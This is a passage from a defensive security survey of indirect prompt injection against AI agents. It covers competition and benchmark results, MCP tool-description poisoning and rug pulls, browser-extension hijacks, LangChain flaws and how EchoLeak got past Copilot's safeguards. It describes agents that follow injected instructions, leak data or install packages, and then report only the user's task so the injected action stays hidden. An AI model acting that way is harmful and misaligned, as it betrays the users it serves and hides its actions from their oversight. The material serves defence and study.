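Across 2,087 successful attacks by existing methods, whether an attack was overt or covert depended largely on what the agent did last. In 70.9% of the overt cases, the agent finished right after the injected action, and its reply tended to report that action. In 67.7% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task before finishing, and its reply covered only that task. A covert success therefore doesn't require the model to deceive anyone. In the invoice example, an assistant that had entered a stranger's account number could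 still truthfully report that a draft for €429.00 awaits approval.

Most agents log their tool calls, so the injected action would appear in the log. But logs are long, and a user who has to read all of them saves little time by using an agent.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

A model can resist every attack in a fixed test set and still fail against a new one, a weakness that matters more in security than elsewhere. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore had people invent attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design it.

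Of the 41 scenarios, 18 covered agents that call tools, 15 covered agents that write code, and 8 covered agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The designers chose harmful actions close to the agent's ordinary work, which makes them harder to recognise than a sudden request for a password.

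In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored whether the visible reply concealed it. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly correlated with robustness.

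These figures depend heavily on which attempts are counted, because participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Neither percentage is the chance that a typical malicious email works, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But the concealment rule makes the count stricter in one respect, because in most scenarios a damaging attack did not count if the agent's reply revealed it.

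The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not begun to run out of working attacks when the competition closed. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can develop an attack on a model that is easy to test and then try it on another. But the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen and failed on every closed model.

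The models in the competition date from 2025, and most ran without the extended reasoning that current products use. Comparisons between them are rough because participants could choose their targets. Gray Swan hid the models' names to limit the effect of these choices, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants, but a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes.

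### One attempt or fifteen

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. The version in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks because they worked on many models, and it also ran the tests. The injected instructions are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money.

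The system card reports the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within *k* attempts. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, this would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

which grows quickly while *p* is small. The last column of the table applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
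| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

In every row, the formula predicts a higher success rate than was measured. Rounding can explain the gap in the first row. Anthropic's counts for Fable 5.1 total 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and that rate gives 1.0% for fifteen attempts. Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap for Opus 5, because even 0.35%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.4%, gives 5.1%.

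The rest probably arises because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose a model is immune in 90% of scenarios, and each attack has a 4% chance of success in the others. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.4%. In the vulnerable scenarios, the probability that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or 46%, so the average over all scenarios is 4.6%. Repeated attempts raise the success rate only in the vulnerable scenarios. Anthropic's breakdown for Fable 5.1 is consistent with this explanation. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and none in ordinary tool use. An average can therefore understate the risk for a company whose agent does the more vulnerable kind of work.

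An attacker can also try many targets instead of repeating attempts on one, so a success rate that looks negligible to one user can be worthwhile for the attacker. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If a different agent reads each copy and has a 0.1% chance of following the instruction, the chance that at least one does so is 63%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

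Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The gap is large, but the models were not all tested under the same conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection but with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic understands that the other developers' models ran through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because some attacks were tailored to those models and would make them look worse. It also chose which benchmarks to publish.

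The rates are low partly because Gray Swan tested these models with a predetermined set of attacks. In the same system card's coding tests, an attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded far more often.

### Agents with live accounts

Simulated tools simplify the setting. A simulated inbox has no real login or delivery, and in the competition the attack had one turn to work. LivePI, the attack tests by Zhao and colleagues, ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and three chat services, a web browser, local files, public code repositories and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. An attack counted as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent's behaviour and the attacker's goal was achieved. If the goal had a side effect, such as an outgoing email or a transfer, the researchers also checked that it had occurred.

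With five different models in OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 cases, but success rates differed sharply by entry point. Zhao and colleagues report that the 15 attacks posted in a group chat by an unverified member succeeded with every model. The lowest overall rate corresponds to 18 successes, so the most resistant model must have followed the malicious instructions in only about 3 of the other 154 cases, most of which used emails, documents and web pages.

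The group chat failures probably have more to do with the harness than with the models. Zhao and colleagues discuss group chat as a case where the role label can mislead the model. If the harness presents every member's message as a request from the user, a model that has learned to obey users will obey strangers in the chat too. A developer can fix this without changing the model, for example by accepting instructions only from the agent owner's account.

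Code repositories were another weak point, but four cases are too few to give a meaningful rate. These cases also differ from the others because the harmful behaviour was in code that the agent downloaded and ran, so the model may never have read an instruction.

INFUSE tests agents on long technical tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. The researchers combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks and ran 19 models in a simple harness that lets the agent type one command per turn. GPT-4o-mini judged that the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs, averaged over the models. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or an altered credential, gave an average of 15.4%. Compared with human judges, GPT-4o-mini tended to miss successful attacks.

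The judged rates for single models range from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but this does not show that it is robust. Its runs often ended early because they reached a spending limit, and the automatic checks found successful attacks in 11.4% of its runs. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, had the highest rate. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so most failed attacks left no warning of the attempt.

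Nguyen and colleagues then repeated 456 combinations in which an attack had succeeded, this time in Claude Code and Codex, whose harnesses offer the model structured tools. The attack succeeded again in only 22.4% of them. This suggests that the harness makes a large difference, but the comparison exaggerates it. The researchers selected combinations in which the attack had succeeded on a single run, and some of those would have failed on a second run in the original harness too.

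### Injections on the public web

Laboratory results do not show how often agents encounter injections in practice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the injections used a small number of recurring templates, which means the number of people who wrote them was much smaller than the number of injections.

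Many of these injections are not attacks on the agent's user. Khodayari and colleagues found text meant to disrupt AI systems, improve someone's reputation, protect a site's content or detect bots. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a similar mixture in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The examples include pranks that change an assistant's tone, instructions to recommend one business over its competitors, and requests that AI systems stay away. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. An agent that ignored every instruction in a web page would also ignore these reasonable requests.

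Injections are hard to count because much of the text that looks like an injection is only discussing them. Google first searched for known phrases, and most of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the surrounding page, and people reviewed the results. This procedure will miss attacks with unusual wording, which a careful attacker would prefer.

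Google found few malicious injections, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Some aimed to steal data and others to delete the user's files, but few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could reflect a modest number of new pages.

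*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming and describes injections as a weapon already in active use. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve the advertisement, and one page with this injection had 24 separate attempts in its code. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked on a deployed ad checker, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against injections. The article gives stronger evidence that criminals are attempting such attacks than that they succeed.

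Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the kinds of injections they found work. In 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time. This highest rate was among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and compliance was lower when the page's structure was left intact. About 70% of the injections they found were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. A harness that strips the markup but keeps this hidden text removes the cues that would help a model recognise the text as out of place. Developers can avoid this by passing on only what a human visitor would see, although some injections are in the visible text.

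These scans cover only what outsiders can observe. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and no public archive contains inboxes, support tickets or private code. An attacker who wants to divert one company's payments has little reason to publish the instruction on a website when an email to the accounts department would reach the right agent.

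## Risks from tool descriptions, connectors and third-party tool servers

An attacker who supplies one of an agent's tools can reach the model more directly than one who emails the agent's inbox. The harness puts the tool's description into the context before the model starts work, while an email enters the context only when the agent reads it. Outside tools also come with their own software, which may have bugs, and they often use the user's logins.

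### How MCP connects a model to a tool

MCP divides the work between a client, which is part of the harness, and a server, which offers tools and runs them. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. If an outside vendor ran the supplier lookup in the invoice example, the list might contain this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "find_supplier",
  "description": "Finds a supplier by company name and returns its number and bank account.",
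  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"company": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["company"]
  }
}
```

The model then calls `find_supplier` like any other tool, but the client passes the call to the vendor's server, which runs the search. Since the July 2026 version of the standard, each request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It includes the protocol version and the client's identity, and the tool's name appears in a header outside the main message. A company's network gateway can therefore block a tool by name without opening the message, but it cannot determine the arguments from the name.

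Most servers need the user's permission to do anything useful. With a remote server, the user typically signs in once, and the client receives an access token, a string that works like a temporary password, and attaches it to later calls. A local server runs on the user's own computer and can open whatever the user can unless something restricts it. In both cases, a misled model can become a "confused deputy", which means it uses the user's access on an attacker's behalf.

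The model may also obey instructions in the tool description itself. Willison warned in April 2025 that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Users rarely read the descriptions, and many harnesses don't show them in full.

### Instructions hidden in a description

For Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer built a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read files containing login credentials and pass their contents in an extra argument. They connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked for a sum. The agent opened the files and sent their contents to the tool's server. Cursor had asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded confirmation window hid the stolen key.

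Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning. Unlike an injection in an email, a poisoned description can reach the model in every conversation, even those where the model never calls the tool.

Invariant Labs recommends showing users the whole tool description and marking the parts that normally only the model sees. This helps if users read it, but an employee who wants to pay an invoice has little reason to. A harness could also use a classifier to screen each new description before anyone approves it. The classifier would make false accepts and false rejects, like any validator. The task is hard because honest descriptions also contain many instructions, such as which tool to call first or how to write a date.

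### How often poisoned descriptions work

Two test sets from 2025 measure this risk. MCPTox has more than 1,300 test cases, built by taking 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools and adding poisoned descriptions meant to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool. Among the 20 models in the original study, OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 72.8% of test cases. Models almost never refused openly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

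MSB, short for MCP Security Bench, covers 12 kinds of attack with 2,000 test cases. Besides poisoned descriptions, it includes tools with deceptively similar names and false error messages, and it runs real tools instead of simulating them. Its main score combines safety with usefulness:

net resilient performance = *U* × (1 − *S*)

where *U* is the share of user tasks the agent completes while under attack and *S* is the attack success rate. A model that does nothing at all gets zero, although no attack succeeds against it. But a model that completes 80% of tasks and falls for 50% of attacks scores 0.40, the same as one that completes 50% and falls for 20%. A company that lets its agent prepare payments should prefer the second model, so it needs to see both numbers. Both studies found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, because they were better at following instructions.

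Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on both sets in *ClawGuard* (they call the second MCPSecurityBench, which appears to be MSB). They also used SkillInject, a newer test that plants instructions in skill files (packages of directions and scripts that extend an agent). ClawGuard is a defence that checks each tool call against rules the user has confirmed. The table gives the average share of attacks that failed.

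| Test | Where the attacker's text is | No added defence | With ClawGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tool descriptions and results | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ChatInject | Web pages, documents and other results | At least 92.8% | 100% |

Without added defences, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded about 38% of the time on MCPTox, compared with at most about 7% for attacks through ordinary content. Where the text appears probably explains part of this gap, since models use tool descriptions to decide how to act. But the tests also use different attacks, and developers have had longer to train their models against attacks through ordinary content, since AgentDojo and InjecAgent date from 2024.

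These tests show the model the poisoned text from the start, so they don't measure whether a harness would notice if a tool description changed later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers, including seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

### Descriptions that change after approval

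A server sends its list of tools each time a client requests it, so the vendor can replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Package libraries have long had a similar problem with programs that turn malicious in an update. DZone, a site for software developers, summarises a June 2026 warning from Microsoft's security team about a case in which a company reviews and approves a tool, the description changes, and the attack succeeds even though each call looks normal by itself.

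Invariant Labs' remedy is pinning. When the user approves a tool, the harness computes a fingerprint

*h* = SHA-256(name, description, schema)

and saves it. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number, and changing even one letter gives a different number. The harness recomputes *h* whenever the server sends its list, and if the result differs from the saved value, it blocks the tool until someone approves the new text.

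Pinning cannot catch a description that was malicious when the user approved it, or a later change in the program behind the description. The vendor of `find_supplier` could make it return a different bank account without changing the entry above. Vendors also change descriptions for good reasons, and a reviewer who has to approve every corrected typo may soon approve changes without reading them.

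The proposal SEP-1766 would make every MCP server publish such fingerprints. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had already built similar checks, reports that the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. The July announcement from the Model Context Protocol project lists neither pinning nor signing among the changes. Even if servers publish fingerprints, the harness will still have to compare them with the value saved at approval, because a malicious server can publish a correct fingerprint of its new text.

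A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, goes further and proposes signed tool definitions. A signature lets the harness confirm who issued a description and that nobody else has altered it. This would stop an impostor from posing as the vendor of `find_supplier`, but a dishonest vendor could still sign a malicious description. The draft is only a proposal, and anyone can submit one to the IETF.

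### One server's text and another server's tool

The model reads the tool descriptions from all connected servers together, so text from one server can change how it uses a tool from another. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and to a malicious server with an addition tool, whose description contained false rules for the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead, and its messages to the user did not mention the change.

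The agent never had to run the addition tool, so a log of tool calls would list only the trusted email tool, and an investigator might blame the wrong company. In the invoice example, a sentence in the description of `find_supplier` could change the account number in `prepare_payment` even though the bank's software had no flaw.

With *n* servers, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways for one server's text to affect another's tools, which means 6 for three servers and 90 for ten. Connecting only the servers that a task needs is therefore an easy protection, although it gives up some of the convenience that led people to adopt MCP. Invariant Labs also recommends controlling the flow of data between servers. Pinning descriptions does little against this risk, because a description can contain a false rule about another server's tool from the first day.

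A more general proposal, SEP-1763, would define interceptors, programs that can inspect, change or block MCP messages between client and server. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that the proposal dates from November 2025 and is still a draft, though it now has a working group and some companies already run systems of this kind. Interceptors can run checks on messages, but someone still has to write a check that recognises a false rule.

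### Ordinary software flaws in connectors

Connectors can also have security flaws of their own, apart from the risk that a model obeys instructions in the text it reads. If the supplier lookup lacked authentication, anyone who found its address could query the register directly. If its token also allowed changes to the register, a bug or a misled model could alter account numbers, even though the task only required reading them. Programmers know how to prevent both problems, but a connector that someone writes in an afternoon and shares online may have had no security review.

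The package itself can also be malicious. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial server for sending email, had worked normally for 15 versions before an update started copying every message to an outside address. A fingerprint of the description would not have revealed this, because the change was in the code. Users who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe. Users of a remote server cannot pin a version, because the vendor decides which code runs.

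*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, examines an MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The server wasn't malicious, but it had a known bug that let users get around its advertised read-only restriction. Someone had disclosed the bug publicly more than a year earlier, yet Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, still offered the unpatched version, which users downloaded more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported it to Docker in January 2026, and the package was removed soon afterwards, but this didn't fix copies that were already running. As with MCP's developer kits, the download count doesn't show how many companies used the package.

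Park argues that agents make such old bugs more dangerous because attackers no longer need their own access to the database to exploit them. An outsider can put instructions in a support ticket, and an agent that reads the ticket may send the harmful command with its own permissions. In Park's example, the agent then posts login tokens from the database in a public comment.

Narrower credentials would limit the damage. If the agent's database account has no permission to write, the agent cannot change data even when the connector's read-only mode is faulty. Preventing unwanted reading is harder. PostgreSQL can restrict access by row, despite Park's objection that role permissions control only which tables an agent can open. But row restrictions help only if the database knows whose request the agent is handling. Many agents use a single account for all customers, so that account would need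 access to every customer's rows.

GitHub's official MCP server has a read-only setting, which is a simple way to narrow access. According to MCP Blog (2026), Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team estimates that only about 17% of users turn it on. This suggests that most users will keep the broader access when the restriction is optional. Some of them need the agent to make changes, so the figure doesn't show how many take an unnecessary risk.

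The setting keeps only the tools that GitHub has labelled as read-only. This is safe enough because users of the server already trust GitHub. But an unknown server writes its own labels, and a malicious one could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The standard therefore requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted hints by default (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Some clients still run tools labelled read-only without asking the user.

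### Clicks that did not come from the user

Browser assistants connect a model to every site where the user is signed in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the company Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. A click on a particular element of Claude's website could start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Browsers mark whether a person or a script made a click, but Claude for Chrome didn't check, so any other extension that could run scripts on Claude's website could start one of these tasks.

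By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and the rating rose to 9.6. The flaw was a confused deputy in ordinary code, because the extension accepted a command without checking who gave it. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the attacker could not write any of the nine prompts, which all came from Anthropic, and the flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user chose.

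In April, the security company LayerX showed that another extension could send Claude for Chrome any prompt, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. As part of the fix, Anthropic restricted outside callers to the nine preset tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this limited the possible requests but not who could make them.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the same code. There was still no patch by 14 July. Anthropic made the extension generally available in August. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes new defences against injected text and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request,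 but does not mention the click flaw. If the flaw remains, the classifier may not help, because the forged click would count as the user's request.

Other companies have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security used one extension to reach the assistants in those four browsers and Claude for Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from a web page controlled by the assistant's maker, and the extension could alter that page. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account.

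In November the same company showed that an extension could get beyond the browser through Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to the Claude desktop program from another device. In the test, described in The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the extension posed as the user and asked Claude to install a package. Claude did not proceed at first because it did not recognize the package, but went ahead after another message in the user's name. Approval prompts protect users only if an attacker cannot click them, and these appeared on a page that the extension controlled, so it could approve them itself.

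Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, the researchers' own report, adds that the extension could be on a different computer if both computers use the same Claude account, so malware on a home computer might reach a work laptop. The team did not demonstrate this. Anthropic accepted the report in May as a duplicate of a problem it already knew about. According to the researchers, it told them in October that it would retire Dispatch by the end of that month. The flaw could still be exploited in early November. Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users, but some existing customers could keep using it. Forever Security reported no real attacks using any of these methods, all of which require a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser.

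### Changes to the standard

The official changes to MCP have mostly concerned logins. According to the project's change list, the June 2025 revision requires a client to name the server for which it wants an access token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Other servers can then reject the token, so a malicious server that obtains it cannot use it elsewhere. The November revision added a way to request permissions step by step (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An assistant could start with permission to read the supplier register and ask for more only when a task needs it, though users may still accept whatever the server requests.

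The July 2026 revision requires clients to check which login service has answered them and ties a client's credentials to the service that issued them. This prevents an attacker from making a client confuse one login service with another. These measures don't cover what a server sends after the user signs in, so a server with a flawless login process can still supply a poisoned description.

The July revision also lets clients save a list of tools for a set time instead of requesting it again. This can delay when a changed description reaches the client, but it doesn't pin the description, because the client accepts the new text after the time runs out.

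Akamai, which sells network security, credits the revision with removing several older risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but expects new ones. Servers can now keep state between calls by giving the model an identifier to pass back as an argument. If a server does not check that the identifier belongs to the user who sends it, one user could reach another's data. Servers can also display interactive pages inside the chat, which an attacker could use to ask for a password in a window the user trusts.

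Directories and central approval help companies limit which servers their employees use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Even if each offered 20 tools, the total would be about 19,000, roughly a ninth of the public MCP tools that Stein sorted for the UK AI Security Institute. Administrators can also approve a server once for the whole organisation, and employees then connect through their existing work accounts. This spares employees a decision that few are equipped to make, but if the server later becomes malicious, it is already connected to everyone in the approved group.

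## Risks when software acts on what the model writes

Injected emails and poisoned tool descriptions change what the model writes, but the harm depends on what the next program does with that text. Displaying it as plain text in a chat window is fairly safe. It is riskier when software runs it as code, sends it to a database as a query, or loads it as an image address.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, calls the failure to check such text improper output handling. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* points out that people can control a model's output through its prompt, so passing that output on unchecked is like giving them indirect access to more functions. For example, if a shop's assistant sends its replies to a system shell, a customer in the chat may be able to run commands on the shop's server. Even without an attacker, a model can write a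 harmful command by mistake.

Improper output handling fell from fifth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications to tenth on the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. For the new list, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. The lower rank doesn't mean these flaws have become rare, because the list only compares risks with one another and its categories overlap. For example, Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assign the steps of a single attack to five categories.

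### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

Web developers have dealt with this kind of flaw for decades. Suppose the program behind `find_supplier` looks up a company name that the model wrote. It could do so in two ways:

```python
# The name becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# The name travels separately from the command
db.execute("SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
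```

In the first version, the apostrophe in "O'Neill Paper" ends the name early, and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. That query would only fail, but someone could choose a name that makes the database do something else. The second version is a parameterised query, which makes the database treat the whole name as a value. This is ordinary SQL injection, with the same flaw and the same fix whether a person or a model wrote the name.

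Model output needs escaping before it goes into a web page. Escaping replaces characters with a special meaning, such as the angle bracket that opens an HTML tag, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. Each destination has its own special characters, so text that is safe on a web page can still be dangerous in a database query or a file path. OWASP recommends choosing the treatment by destination and checking model output as strictly as user input.

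Parameterised queries protect only the values inserted into a command that the developer has already written. If a tool lets the model write the whole query, there is no fixed command, so parameterisation doesn't help. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, and the model writes a valid query that does so. Escaping would not prevent this, but using a database account without permission to delete tables would.

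The comparison also fails for the text that the model reads, since no escaping can separate instructions from data in an email.

### A calculator that could run any program

LangChain, a framework for building applications around language models, had a component called LLMMathChain that was meant to do arithmetic correctly. The model wrote Python code for the calculation, and the component ran it with `exec`, which executes any Python code it receives. PAL had used the same approach to raise accuracy on problems with large numbers.

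But Python can also read files, delete them and open network connections, with all the permissions of the application that runs it. Anyone who could influence the question could try to make the model write a program that did these things, and the component, which was meant to correct arithmetic, would run it.

The official record is the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws. It covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131 and lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. A 2025 assessment added by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation. The score reflects the worst case, and an application that took questions only from trusted staff would have been at much less risk.

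LangChain's source code shows that the component later required numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. This narrowed what the model's text could do, but CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) reports that in version 0.0.245, an attacker could still run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluation function. LangChain released a patch in version 0.0.308 and made numexpr optional to install. Applications that didn't use the calculator could then leave numexpr out, but those that did still depended on it being safe.

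LangChain has since deprecated the component. Its documentation page, *LLMMathChain*, gives sample code for a replacement calculator that still uses numexpr but passes it only two named values, pi and e.

A stricter option is a typed interpreter, which accepts only the types of value and the operations that the developer has listed. Python can turn text into a tree of operations without running it, and a short function can then work through the tree:

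```python
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def value(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
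    raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")
```

For the Harbour Paper invoice, the model would write `12 * 18.50 + 3 * 64.00 + 15.00`, and the function would return 429.0. The function accepts only numbers and the four operations, so an attempt to open a file produces an error. The list leaves out powers because a very short expression with powers can keep a computer busy indefinitely. The harness should also limit the length of the text, since a deeply nested expression can crash the program that reads it.

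### Data that comes back as an object

A second LangChain flaw did not involve code written by the model. Programs often convert objects in memory to text to store or send them (serialisation), and later convert the text back (deserialisation). LangChain marks its own objects in the text with a reserved key. Ordinary data can contain the same key, so the software has to escape it, which means marking it as ordinary data.

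Two LangChain functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not escape user data containing the "lc" key, which LangChain uses to mark its own serialized objects. When that data was loaded, LangChain treated it as a genuine LangChain object, according to the CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). This record, for CVE-2025-68664, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

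According to LangChain's own advisory, also listed in GCVE's public database as *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the most common route for an attack was through the model's response. Besides the visible reply, a response includes fields of additional data, which an injection can influence. Some of LangChain's streaming functions serialised and deserialised those fields automatically, so an application could be attacked this way even if its developers had never called the faulty functions themselves.

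A forged object could load secrets from the application's environment, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It could also create other objects, though an existing check limited these to classes from LangChain's own packages. Some of these objects make network calls or access files as soon as they are created.

LangChain fixed the escaping in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. It also restricted loading to a list of permitted objects, stopped automatic access to secrets and blocked a type of template that can run code. These restrictions broke some existing applications, but they protect against future escaping bugs. CISA's assessment, made the day after publication, lists a proof of concept but no real attacks.

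Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, describes the general problem as treating "attacker-shaped data as trusted structure". The text in this case came from the application's own serialiser, so a developer may be less suspicious of it than of a file from a stranger. An agent's stored memory has a similar weakness.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that an employee can open. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

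The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions, including an image in its reply and putting confidential data in the image's address. The chat window tried to load the image, as browsers normally do, and this sent the data to the attacker's server, while the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

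Copilot could not send emails by itself, and Microsoft had put three safeguards in the way:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier for incoming text | Block emails with instructions for Copilot | The email read like an ordinary request to a person |
| Filter for outgoing links | Remove links to outside sites from replies | It recognised one notation for links but missed another valid one |
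| Content security policy | Let the chat window load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch addresses from other sites |

Each safeguard had a gap that the others did not cover. The classifier looked for suspicious wording, the filter for a certain notation and the policy for an unapproved site. None checked whether a reply would send internal data to an address supplied by an outsider. Fixing only the policy would have stopped the image from loading, but the attacker could still have used an ordinary link and waited for someone to click it.

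Aim Labs could also work on getting past the safeguards one at a time. As with Lean's proof checkers, multiplying the separate failure rates does little to predict whether someone looking for a way past all of them will find one.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and published the advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and the GCVE (2025) record also lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the severity 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, mainly because its score did not count the leak as crossing from one security domain into another.

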